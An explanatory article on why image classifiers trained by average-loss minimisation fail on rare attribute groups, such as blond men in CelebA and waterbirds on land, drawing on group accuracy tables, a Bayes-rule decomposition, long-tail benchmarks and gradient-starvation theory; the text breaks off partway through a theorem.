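# Why Rare Attributes Become Hard Examples for Image Classifiers

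## Attributes, groups and hard examples in image classification

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of weights until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example photographs, and researchers then measure its accuracy on photographs they held back. That accuracy is an average, so it can hide poor results on some kinds of photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network, ResNet50, to tell blond hair from dark hair in pictures of celebrities. It classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men, which is worse than random guessing.

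Later experiments on the same images gave similar results. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an accuracy of 95.3% on average and 44.9% on the worst group. In *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert measured 90.1% and 49.7%.

Some images are hard for classifiers however common they are. CIFAR-100 is a benchmark of small photographs with equal numbers in each of its 100 classes. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (Pukowski and Osmani, 2025) found that networks recognised 95% of the motorcycles in it and only 51% of the boys. Blond men make up fewer than one in a hundred of the training pictures, but that alone doesn't show that rarity makes them hard to classify. The argument that it does depends on some definitions.

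### What average loss rewards

The standard training method is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It starts from a loss function ℓ, which gives each training image a penalty: close to zero when the network puts a high probability on the correct label, large when it puts a low one. ERM then looks for the weights θ with the smallest average penalty over all n training images:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

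Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label and f is the network. In practice, the software takes a small batch of images (128 in the hair-colour experiment), calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch, makes it, and repeats with the next batch.

The training objective is the mean loss over all n photographs, so each photograph has a weight of 1/n. This is equivalent to a weighted sum of each group's mean loss, where the weight is the group's share of the data. The objective has no additional penalty for errors concentrated in one small group. Blond men make up 0.85% of the data, and non-blond women outnumber them by about 52 to 1, so lowering the mean loss on non-blond women by 0.01 improves the objective about as much as lowering it on blond men by 0.5.

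### Labels, attributes and two datasets

The label is what the classifier has to output. An attribute is any other property of the image, such as the background, the lighting, or the sex or skin tone of the person in it. Which property is the label depends on the task, so sex is an attribute when the task is to classify hair colour but would be the label if the task were to classify sex. Core features are the parts of the image that define the label and keep their meaning in new data. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write each image as a pair, with a core part and a spurious part. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, the duck is the core part and the lake the spurious part.

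A group is the set of all images that share a label and an attribute value. Two labels and two attribute values make four groups.

Much of the research on this problem uses the same two datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built one of them, Waterbirds, to study the problem. They cut birds out of photographs from a bird-identification dataset and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Some of the labels are wrong, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also includes results on a "Corrected Waterbirds".

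CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs annotated with many attributes. In the usual task, the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the attribute is sex (recorded as male or female). The correlation between the two was already in the photographs rather than introduced by design.

The group counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The accuracies, all for standard training, come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

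| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 4,795 | | 5,794 | |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 72.6% |
| **CelebA** | 162,770 | | 19,962 | |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | 95.1% |
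| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | 99.3% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | 89.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 | 47.2% |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they could give each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the test set. CelebA's test set is as skewed as its training set and has only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. For one of their CelebA models, Sagawa and colleagues reported a statistical uncertainty of 3.7 points in worst-group accuracy, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

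### Worst-group accuracy

The usual remedy for a misleading average is to report the minimum over groups:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of P(prediction = y | label y, attribute a)

For the CelebA figures in the table this is min(95.1, 99.3, 89.1, 47.2) = 47.2%. The average weights the same four numbers by group share:

0.440 × 95.1 + 0.411 × 99.3 + 0.141 × 89.1 + 0.009 × 47.2 ≈ 95.6%

Blond men contribute about 0.4 points to that total. A classifier would score 95.2% if it got every one of them wrong and 96.0% if it got every one right, so anyone choosing between models by average accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

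The Waterbirds test set has different group proportions from the training set, so average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by their training shares, which gives an average of 97.3% for the four Waterbirds accuracies in the table. Weighting them by their test set shares gives 85.9%.

Le and colleagues distinguish the worst group from the minority group because the first is defined by a model's performance and the second by the makeup of the data. The two are usually the same group, as they are in both halves of the table.

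Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody thought to define. When Le and colleagues sorted the CelebA faces by beard instead of sex, one of their standard networks scored 37.5% on blond people with beards, against 50.2% on blond men. Worst-group accuracy also does not measure precision, the share of a model's "blond" predictions that are correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared thousands of trained models and found that on several datasets those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For example, a model that found 90% of the blond men in the CelebA test set but also called 10% of the non-blond men blond would pick out 162 blond men along with some 750 non-blond men.

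People with rare attributes face their own group's error rate, which can be much higher than the average. This matters little when the task is classifying hair colour, but Le and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate benign from malignant skin lesions. In their image collection, nearly half the benign cases have coloured patches stuck to the skin and no malignant case does, so they digitally added patches to malignant images to supply the missing group. Average accuracy was 86.9%, but worst-group accuracy was 34.4%, so a patient in the worst group would get the wrong answer about two times in three.

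### Three kinds of skew

A group can be small for different reasons. Yang and colleagues write the probability of a label as a product that includes one factor for skew in the labels and another for skew in the attributes. Class imbalance affects the label factor, while attribute imbalance and spurious correlation both affect the attribute factor.

Class imbalance depends only on how often each label appears. For example, only 15% of the CelebA training images show blond hair, and 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds.

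Attribute imbalance means that some attribute values are much rarer than others. For example, water backgrounds appear in 26% of the Waterbirds training images. An attribute can be imbalanced without being correlated with the label. If 95% of the cats and 95% of the dogs in a set of photographs appear in daylight, darkness does not help distinguish cats from dogs, but the network still has few night pictures to learn from.

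A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the classifier is used. In CelebA, for example, women make up 94% of the blond people and 52% of the rest. This correlation accurately describes the training set, but a classifier that relies on it can misclassify blond men. Rudner and colleagues note that in chest X-ray collections, the diagnosis can correlate with the patient's age, the scanning position, or even the font of the text printed on the image.

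Yang and colleagues mark Waterbirds as having class imbalance, attribute imbalance and a spurious correlation. Their table lists only class imbalance and a spurious correlation for CelebA, presumably because men appear in 42% of its training images and so are not rare overall. But men are under 6% of the blond people, so counting within each class would show attribute imbalance in CelebA too.

Waterbirds is useful for observing the failure but poorly suited to separating its causes, at least without changing the group proportions. The 56 waterbirds on land have the rarer label, the 184 landbirds on water have the rarer background, and both groups break the correlation between bird type and background. Accuracy on the two groups is almost identical, at 72.6% and 73.3%, so it is impossible to tell from these figures alone which skew caused the errors.

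### Three senses of "hard"

Researchers have not agreed on what "hard example" means. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) argues that the term lacks a rigorous definition, and *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) describes how its meaning varies between subfields, from misclassification in one to uncertainty in another. Most uses fall into three senses.

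An image can be hard in the sense that the network **misclassifies** it, but this can depend on whether the image was in the training set. The ResNet50 that failed on most blond men at test time had reached at least 99.9% accuracy on every group's training images, so by the end of training almost no blond man in the training set was hard by this definition. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, use a cleaner measure, the consistency score. They train many networks (250 in their main experiments), each on a random 90% of the data, and count how often the networks that never trained on an image classify it correctly.

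An image can be hard because the network **learns it late**. The usual measure is the training step after which the network always classifies the image correctly. A related measure is the number of forgetting events, in which the network classifies an image correctly in one pass through the data and misclassifies it in the next.

Or the network can have **low confidence** in the correct label. The simplest measure is the probability it gives that label. A more informative measure is the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means a wrong answer. Pukowski and Osmani show a picture of a frog that a trained network labelled "frog" with a probability of 0.497 and "deer" with 0.488. The margin, computed here from those probabilities, was about 0.01. This shows that the two labels were nearly tied, whereas the probability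 for "frog" alone would suggest middling difficulty.

The three senses tend to go together. Baldock and colleagues identified the layer at which a network's final prediction is effectively settled. Images whose predictions were settled in early layers were, on average, learned sooner, classified more accurately and predicted with a wider margin over the second-choice class.

One type of exception is especially relevant to rare attributes. Some images, in Baldock and colleagues' phrase, look like a different class. Their ResNet18 networks classified birds in flight against a blue sky as airplanes. On images of this type, different networks settle early on the same wrong answer. The images are hard because the network misclassifies them, but it has high confidence in its wrong answer and low confidence in the correct label. A blond man whom the network classifies as dark-haired could be a case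 of this type or one the network is uncertain about, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish them.

*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) addresses the disagreement by rescaling several measures, including learning speed, forgetting and average margin, and averaging them into one hardness value per image. It combines them because each captures a different aspect of difficulty. A single value is convenient for ranking images. However, an image the network gets confidently wrong can receive the same value as one it learned late but correctly.

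## How attribute frequencies shift a classifier's predictions

Most research on rare training data is about rare classes. If a collection has thousands of images of dogs and only a few of pandas, a network trained on it tends to label an unclear image of a panda as a dog. Researchers call such a collection long-tailed, with a few common classes forming the head and many rare ones forming the tail. Recent work still measures rarity by class. For example, *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses the usual split into classes with many, medium and few training images.

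The standard correction for rare classes comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of a label y given an image x is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y), where p(y) is the label's share of the training data. If a skewed p(y) is the only problem, dividing the network's output by p(y) fixes it. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, objected that this works only if each class contains the same mix of images in training and in use. If nearly all the doves in the training set are white but half the doves in use are brown, dividing by p(y) corrects for the number of doves but not for the change in their color.

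### Splitting the probability into three terms

Tang and colleagues describe an image by its core features c and its attributes a. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | c, a) = p(c, a | y) × p(y) / p(c, a)

The numerator contains p(c, a | y), which equals p(c | y) × p(a | y, c). The denominator equals p(c) × p(a | c). Substituting both and regrouping gives

p(y | c, a) = [p(c | y) / p(c)] × [p(a | y, c) / p(a | c)] × p(y)

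The three factors are the core term, the attribute term and the class term. The derivation does not require core features and attributes to be independent, or a network to be able to separate them. Yang and colleagues use the same formula to analyze skewed data.

The attribute term is the attribute's frequency in class y divided by its frequency among all images with the same core features. A value above 1 raises the probability of y, and a value below 1 lowers it. All the frequencies in the formula come from the training set, so it describes an ideal classifier for the training distribution. A real network only approximates this classifier. ERM pushes the network towards it because the expected value of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities.

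The attribute term leads to two kinds of error. If brown feathers are rarer among doves than among other birds with similar feathers, the term is below 1 for a brown dove, so the classifier gives it a lower "dove" probability than a white one. The second error affects images of a different class. Tang and colleagues give the example of tractors, which photographers usually capture in fields. Field backgrounds are much more common for tractors than for other wheeled vehicles, so a field raises the term for "tractor" far above 1. The classifier can then mistake a harvester in a field for a tractor. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which classifiers mistake dogs in water for drakes.

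### A worked example

Suppose 95% of bird species A are white and 5% are brown, while species B is half white and half brown. A photograph shows a bird whose core features (beak, body shape) favour A by 4 to 1, after allowing for how common the two species are. For simplicity, assume that plumage colour doesn't depend on the other features within a species.

If the bird is white, the odds for A become 4 × 0.95/0.50 = 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88. If it is brown, they become 4 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.4 to 1, a probability of 0.29. The classifier therefore labels a brown A as B, even though it correctly labels a white A with the same beak and body. It also labels a white B with these core features as A, with a probability of 0.88.

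White plumage multiplies the odds for A by 1.9, while brown plumage divides them by 10. A common attribute can't raise the odds much because its frequency cannot exceed 100%, but a rare one can lower them almost without limit. A brown bird needs core evidence of more than 10 to 1 in favour of A to be labelled A, so the classifier may label a brown A correctly in a clear photograph but not in an unclear one.

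To maximize average accuracy, a classifier should still use plumage. Of 100 birds with these core features, 80 are As (76 white, 4 brown) and 20 are Bs (10 white, 10 brown). A classifier that ignores plumage predicts A every time and gets 80 right. One that uses plumage gets 86 right but misclassifies all four brown As. In a region where half the As are brown, the classifier that uses plumage gets only 50 out of 100 right, while the one that ignores it still gets 80.

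### The same odds in Waterbirds and CelebA

Under the same simplifying assumption, the attribute and class terms combine into p(a | y) × p(y), the share of the training set that has both the label and the attribute. So before core features are taken into account, the ideal classifier's probability for each label is proportional to the size of the group with that label and attribute. Non-blond men outnumber blond men in CelebA's training set by 48 to 1, so the odds for a picture of a man start at 48 to 1 against "blond".

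The table sets these starting odds, calculated from the group counts given earlier, beside the test accuracies for standard training.

| Group | Starting odds for the correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | | |
| Non-blond men | 48 to 1 | 99.3% |
| Non-blond women | 3.1 to 1 | 95.1% |
| Blond women | 1 to 3.1 | 89.1% |
| Blond men | 1 to 48 | 47.2% |
| **Waterbirds** | | |
| Landbird on land | 62 to 1 | 99.3% |
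| Waterbird on water | 5.7 to 1 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 1 to 5.7 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 1 to 62 | 72.6% |

In both datasets, groups with worse odds have lower accuracy, but the odds match the size of the drops less well. Waterbirds on land start with odds eleven times worse than landbirds on water, yet the network classifies the two groups about equally well. Perhaps waterbirds are easier to recognise by their shape, or the trained network is not close to the ideal classifier. The odds alone can't predict accuracy because they leave out the strength of the core evidence.

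### Measuring the skew of a dataset

Yang and colleagues summarise each kind of skew in a single number. For imbalance they use normalized entropy. The entropy of an attribute A is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), and dividing it by the logarithm of the number of attribute values puts it on a scale from 0 (one value only) to 1 (all values equally common). The same formula with labels in place of attributes measures class imbalance. For spurious correlation they use normalized mutual information:

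normalized I(A; Y) = 2 × I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

I(A; Y) measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The normalized value is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

For the training counts, these formulas give Waterbirds an attribute entropy of 0.82, a label entropy of 0.78 and a mutual information of 0.67. For CelebA the values are 0.98, 0.61 and 0.11. By this measure the correlation in CelebA is about six times weaker, yet accuracy on its worst group is much lower (47.2% against 72.6%). Mutual information is an average over the whole dataset, so, like average accuracy, it is barely affected by a group as small as blond men. Attribute entropy over the whole dataset can also hide an imbalance within one class. It is 0.98 for CelebA overall but 0.32 among blond people.

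These numbers are useful for describing a dataset, but they are poor predictors of how badly a classifier will perform on its smallest group.

### When a rare attribute should cost nothing

An attribute can have low entropy and zero mutual information with the label, in which case its rarity does not change the ideal classifier's predictions. In the earlier example, cats and dogs are both photographed in daylight 95% of the time, so darkness is equally rare for both. Then p(a | y, c) equals p(a | c), and the attribute term is exactly 1. Similarly, if 95% of both bird species were white, a brown bird and a white bird with the same core features would both get a probability of 0.80 for A.

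Tang and colleagues make this point in their appendix, where they call such attributes benign. Their examples are mostly attributes like rotation, cropping and viewpoint. They think nearly all semantic attributes, such as colour or posture, depend on the class to some degree, which is plausible for a dataset with a thousand classes. But their point implies that the penalty for a rare attribute comes from differences between classes, which several published statements omit.

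Yang and colleagues define attribute imbalance within a single class, as attribute a being much more common in it than a′. They say that the class therefore gets a much higher probability when the image has a. This doesn't follow, because if a′ is just as rare in every other class, the denominators p(a | c) and p(a′ | c) are skewed by the same ratio and the effect cancels. They note themselves that attributes independent of the label drop out of the formula. Similarly, Zhou, Ye and colleagues say that dogs in water are misclassified mainly because water is scarce in dog pictures. For the formula to predict these errors, water must also be relatively more common in pictures of drakes.

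Zhou, Wu and Yang (2025) give a correct version of the argument in *Class and Attribute-Aware Logit Adjustment for Generalized Long-Tail Learning*. They write that classifiers mistake dark doves for crows because white feathers are far more common than dark ones among doves, while the reverse is true among crows. Their method extends the division by p(y) to attributes by also multiplying the output by the ratio of p(x | y) in use to p(x | y) in training. Because p(x | y) in use isn't known in advance, they estimate the ratio from each image's nearest neighbours.

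The attribute term also has no effect when the core features determine the class. If only doves have a certain combination of beak and body, then every image with that combination shows a dove, so p(a | c) equals p(a | dove, c) and the term is 1 whatever the colour. In their appendix, Tang and colleagues define core features as components that an object has if and only if it belongs to the class. Under that definition, the attribute term could never matter. Their tractor example avoids this problem because its only core feature is a wheel, which harvesters also have. So the formula explains errors only where the classifier is uncertain about the core features, because the picture is small or unclear or because the network hasn't learned the features well.

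Mismatched images are not necessarily harder in themselves. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) shows this with a simple model that has one core feature and one spurious feature. Each feature is a number with random noise of variance 1. In the matched group, the core and spurious features have means of size μ_c and μ_s, both with the same sign as the label. In the mismatched group, the spurious feature's mean has the opposite sign. A linear classifier built for the matched group weights the core feature by μ_c and the spurious feature by μ_s, then adds them. One built for the mismatched group subtracts the weighted spurious feature instead. The two classifiers have the same error rate when each is used on its own group.

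Problems arise when the same classifier is used for both groups. With μ_c = 1 and μ_s = 1.5, the classifier built for the matched group correctly classifies 96% of that group but 24% of the mismatched group. A classifier that uses only the core feature correctly classifies 84% of each group.

### What small numbers add

A classifier may well do worse on night pictures even if darkness is equally rare for cats and dogs. The formula assumes exact frequencies, but a network has to estimate them from a limited sample. If each class is expected to have about five night pictures, a particular training set could easily contain three of cats and seven of dogs. Darkness would then favour "dog" by 7 to 3 in the training data, and the network would have to learn what a cat looks like in the dark from only three pictures.

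Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate how easily a rare class can become correlated with an unrelated feature by chance. They consider a class with n training images and an unrelated feature that is present in each image with probability one half. The chance that the feature takes the same value in all n images is 2^(1−n), which is 1 for one image, 1 in 16 for five, and 1 in 512 for ten. Because images have many features, some can still match by chance in a class with ten images. Among a thousand independent features of this kind, about two would take the same value in all ten.

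Images of the other class can reveal the coincidence, since about half of them will have the feature too. But this fails for features that are rare everywhere, such as a copyright tag, and Hackstein and Bender expect extra majority images to help less once the imbalance becomes severe. Their calculation concerns rare classes. It also applies to a rare attribute if we treat the few night pictures as a small dataset of their own, in which an irrelevant feature can happen to separate the cats from the dogs.

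In one comparison, researchers trained classifiers on two versions of CelebA, one labelled for smiling and one for sex, and on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue. They kept ten majority images for every minority image and doubled both classes, taking the minority from 100 images to 200. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 77.2% to 84.5% for smiling, from 82.3% to 86.7% for sex, and from 86.9% to 92.0% for tissue. The minority's share of the data didn't change, so its number of images (or the size of the whole set) must matter as well as its proportion.

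*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) describes the same problem for pure noise. When an input has more dimensions than there are training examples, noise that is independent of the label still correlates with it in the sample. However, *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (2024) concludes that raising a minority group's share of the training data need not improve accuracy on that group, based on an analysis of a network with one hidden layer trained on data from a mixture of Gaussians. The spread of the data within each group also affects the outcome.

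### The generalized long-tail benchmarks

Tang and colleagues built two benchmarks to measure the effect of rare attributes with class imbalance removed. The larger one, ImageNet-GLT, uses photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Because ImageNet has no attribute labels, they used clusters of similar images instead. They passed every image through a pre-trained ResNet50, which turns it into a list of 2,048 numbers, and used a clustering algorithm (k-means) to sort the images of each class into six clusters. The clusters tend to differ in attributes such as background and material.

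They then set the proportions so that in every class the two largest clusters together supply 70% of the 114 training images (about 80), the middle two 20% (about 23) and the smallest two 10% (about 11). The test set has ten images from each cluster of each class, 60,000 in all. Within each set, all classes are the same size, so only the mix of clusters changes between training and testing.

A standard network (ResNeXt-50) correctly classified 57.0% of the test images from common clusters, 40.1% from medium ones and 28.1% from rare ones, for an overall accuracy of 41.7%. On an ordinary test set, with the same proportions as the training data, these three accuracies would average 50.7%, obscuring nine points of the drop in accuracy.

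| Training method | Common clusters | Medium | Rare | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.0% | 40.1% | 28.1% | 41.7% |
| Classifier retraining (cRT) | 57.5% | 39.7% | 27.6% | 41.6% |
| Balanced softmax | 56.5% | 39.8% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| LDAM | 59.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 42.7% |
| Invariant feature learning | 61.4% | 44.8% | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| Random augmentation | 62.4% | 45.0% | 31.5% | 46.3% |
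| Random augmentation with invariant feature learning | 67.4% | 51.6% | 37.5% | 52.1% |

cRT, balanced softmax and LDAM correct for imbalanced class sizes. Here the classes are equal in size, so the methods have almost nothing to correct, and all three leave accuracy on the rare clusters near 28%. This was nearly inevitable, though Tang and colleagues treat it as a failure of the methods. The result does show that class imbalance cannot explain the 29-point gap between common and rare clusters.

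Methods that emphasise difficult images did no better. Focal loss, which reduces the weight of images the network already classifies confidently, reached 39.6% overall accuracy. Learning from Failure reached 40.1%. It trains a second, deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the images that network gets wrong. Both methods scored below standard training, but Tang and colleagues ran them with default settings, and tuning might have changed that.

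Their own method, invariant feature learning, starts with 60 passes of ordinary training. It then builds a second version of the training set in which the 20% of each class with the lowest confidence make up 80% of the images. The network continues training on both versions, with an added penalty that pulls each image's features towards the average for its class. The second version is essential, since the penalty lowered accuracy to 40.0% when used with the original data alone. This is presumably because the average then mostly reflects the common attributes. If 90% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow, for example, pulling features towards the banana average strengthens the reliance on colour.

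Invariant feature learning raised accuracy by 3.4 points on rare clusters and 4.4 points on common ones. Random augmentation, which distorts the training images, had nearly the same effect. The gap between common and rare clusters is between 29 and 31 points in every row of the table, so these methods improved the classifiers overall without substantially narrowing it.

The second benchmark, MSCOCO-GLT, has 29 classes of objects cropped from larger photographs and 196 human-annotated attributes. One object can have several attributes, so Tang and colleagues could not balance them exactly. They picked test images one at a time to make the attribute frequencies as even as possible. With the same training set, accuracy was 72.3% on a test set with the usual mix of attributes and 63.8% on the more even one. The corresponding accuracies on ImageNet-GLT were 42.5% and 34.8%.

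Also balancing the classes in MSCOCO-GLT's training set lowered accuracy further, to 50.2%. People make up over 40% of the original set, and evening out the classes shrank it from 144,000 images to 32,000. The loss of data outweighed any benefit from balancing. LDAM was an exception to the failure of class-based methods, reaching 55.5% on the balanced classes, ahead of invariant feature learning at 52.9%. LDAM uses a wider margin for rarer classes. When the classes are equal in size, it uses the same margin for all of them, so its gain presumably has little to do with rarity.

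A later method by Zhou, Ye and colleagues has similar accuracy. With balanced classes, they report 51.1% on ImageNet-GLT, one point below the last row of the table, and 56.9% on MSCOCO-GLT, two points below the 58.9% that an ensemble of networks with invariant feature learning had already reached. Their method adjusts the network's scores for each image, guided by an additional set of images. They balanced that set by sorting each class into six k-means clusters, as Tang and colleagues did for the test set, so their method uses information about the test that standard training lacks. Their main idea is to edit foregrounds and backgrounds in the additional images, but a version without this editing reached 49.5% on ImageNet-GLT.

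### Rare clusters or odd images

A cluster may be small because its images are strange, which could also explain the drop from 57.0% to 28.1%. The object might be seen from behind, half out of the frame, or wrongly labelled, and such images would be hard to classify however many of them the training set contained. Tang and colleagues' clustering method makes this more plausible. They used a ResNet50 that had already learned to tell ImageNet's classes apart, so images it did not clearly recognise as members of their class could well have ended up together, away from the main clusters.

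Tang and colleagues rule this out by assumption. They take the core term to be constant within a class, so every picture of a dove is assumed to show its core features equally well. Any difference in the network's confidence between two doves must then come from attributes. To support this, they show that the network's score for the correct class rises with an image's similarity to the class average, and they argue that the average mostly reflects common attributes. But a blurred photograph of a white dove would also be far from the average and get a low score, so we would expect the same trend under either explanation.

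Some of the clusters are probably closer to separate kinds of object than to attributes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-center Loss*, found that "garage" covers three very different sorts of picture: the outside of a garage, the inside with a car, and the inside without one. They give such a class several averages instead of one. They also propose a way to find mislabelled images, mainly by checking whether an image belongs to a very small cluster or lies at the edge of a larger one. They acknowledge that this is risky because a black swan, for example, can look like a labelling mistake. Treating small clusters as probable errors flags much the same images that a benchmark would include if it treated those clusters as rare attributes.

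Chen, Ma and colleagues defined 20 types of attribute, such as colour, material and shape, with over 300 values between them, in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025). They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to assign each image one value of each type. In all 12 datasets they examined, a few values were common and many were rare. Networks generally did well on images with a common value, but their accuracy on images with a rare value varied and was sometimes low.

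Chen and colleagues suspect that a rare colour often comes with an ordinary shape, which compensates for it. They therefore ranked the values of each attribute type within a class from common to rare and added up each image's 20 ranks. Accuracy fell steadily as this total rose. The mixed result on single attributes may also have arisen because they counted rarity only within each class. By the Bayes formula, a value that is rare in every class should do little harm. The total still does not show whether images are hard because their attributes are rare or because the images are odd, since a photograph that is unusual for its class in 20 respects is both. Separating the two explanations would require a training set in which the same images are common.

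## Why the spurious attribute is learned first

The Bayes formula describes an ideal classifier for the training data. A real network starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, learning some features much faster than others. Networks usually learn simple features before complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the label better, a tendency called simplicity bias. In Waterbirds, for example, a network can tell water from land by colour and texture across most of the picture, but it needs finer details, such as the beak and feet, to tell a duck from a crow.

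### Gradient descent as a sum of pulls

Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and the network gives each image a single output h, which is positive when it predicts +1. The margin is m = y × h, and the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). A network that gives both labels a probability of one half has a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

As gradient descent adjusts the weights in tiny steps, the output for any image x changes at the rate

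dh(x)/dt = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) × yᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the network currently assigns to the correct label of training image i. K is the neural tangent kernel, and K(x, xᵢ) measures how much a weight change that raises the output for image i also raises the output for x. It is large when the network processes the two images in similar ways. Most of the theory below treats K as fixed during training, which is accurate only for extremely wide networks.

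Each training image pulls the outputs for similar images towards its own label. The pull is strong when the network is wrong about the image and weak when it is already right.

At the start of training, every pᵢ is close to one half, so every image has about the same influence on the network. In Waterbirds, 4,555 of the 4,795 training images push the network to link water with waterbirds and land with landbirds, and the other 240 push it the opposite way. The net push is 90% of what it would be if all the images pushed the same way. The bird itself matches the label in all 4,795 images, so by this count alone the network should learn the birds slightly faster than the backgrounds.

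But the pulls also depend on K, and images with the same kind of background tend to be more alike than images with the same kind of bird. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) plotted 1,000 Waterbirds images by similarity and found that they cluster by background. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that a trained ResNet50 and CLIP represent as very similar, and the pairs share a background even when the birds look quite different.

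Lim and colleagues calculated how such clusters affect learning speed in a linear network, which has no activation functions. The network's output is a sum of components, and the error in each shrinks exponentially at a rate set by a number called its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is the average variance within the clusters plus a term that grows with a cluster's share of the data. For example, two clusters might each have a variance of 0.1 and a centre at distance 1 from the origin, with the centres at right angles. If one cluster holds 95% of the data and the other 5%, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the first cluster's direction seven times as fast.

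### Gradient starvation

The factor 1 − pᵢ shrinks as the network becomes confident about an image. Once a network can classify most images by their background, those images contribute little to learning other features, such as the shape of the birds. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. In its example, every image of a class contains one feature and only some contain a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. The second feature always indicates the class, but the network learns it slowly and has low confidence in images that contain only that feature.

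Suppose a classifier uses only the background, and the background matches the label in 95% of the images. The classifier's confidence p in the label the background indicates rises until the pulls from the majority and minority images balance, when 0.95 × (1 − p) = 0.05 × p, or p = 0.95. Each majority image then pulls with a strength of 0.05, down from 0.5 at the start, and each minority image with a strength of 0.95. These pulls cancel on the background, but on the bird they add up to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. That is about a fifth of the initial 0.5, and half of it comes from the 5% of images in the minority.

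In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified setting with two weakly coupled features of unequal strength and a network with a fixed kernel.

They also demonstrated this by training a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer, and several common regularization methods did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large outputs did, because it stops the network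 from becoming very confident from one feature.

Lim and colleagues showed that this penalty does not always remove the reliance on shortcuts, so starvation can't be the whole explanation. With a strong penalty, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn by minimizing squared error, and that boundary still depends on cluster size. In the example with two clusters, the fully trained network gives a weight of 0.90 to the direction of the large cluster and 0.33 to that of the small one. With no variance within the clusters, both weights would be 1. The imbalance can therefore persist after training converges, even when overconfidence isn't a problem.

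Gradient starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the dominant feature works equally well on the test data, ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting.

### A theorem about the start of training

Fazla and Hashemi derived a condition under which a classifier gets worse on minority images before it gets better. Each image has a label y and an attribute a, both +1 or −1, which match in a fraction α of the images. The network's output is the sum of two separate parts, one for core features and one for spurious features. In every image, the core features have strength β_c and the spurious features have strength β_s. These strengths determine the kernel, in which two images with the same label raise each other's output by β_c, and two with the same attribute value raise it by β_s.

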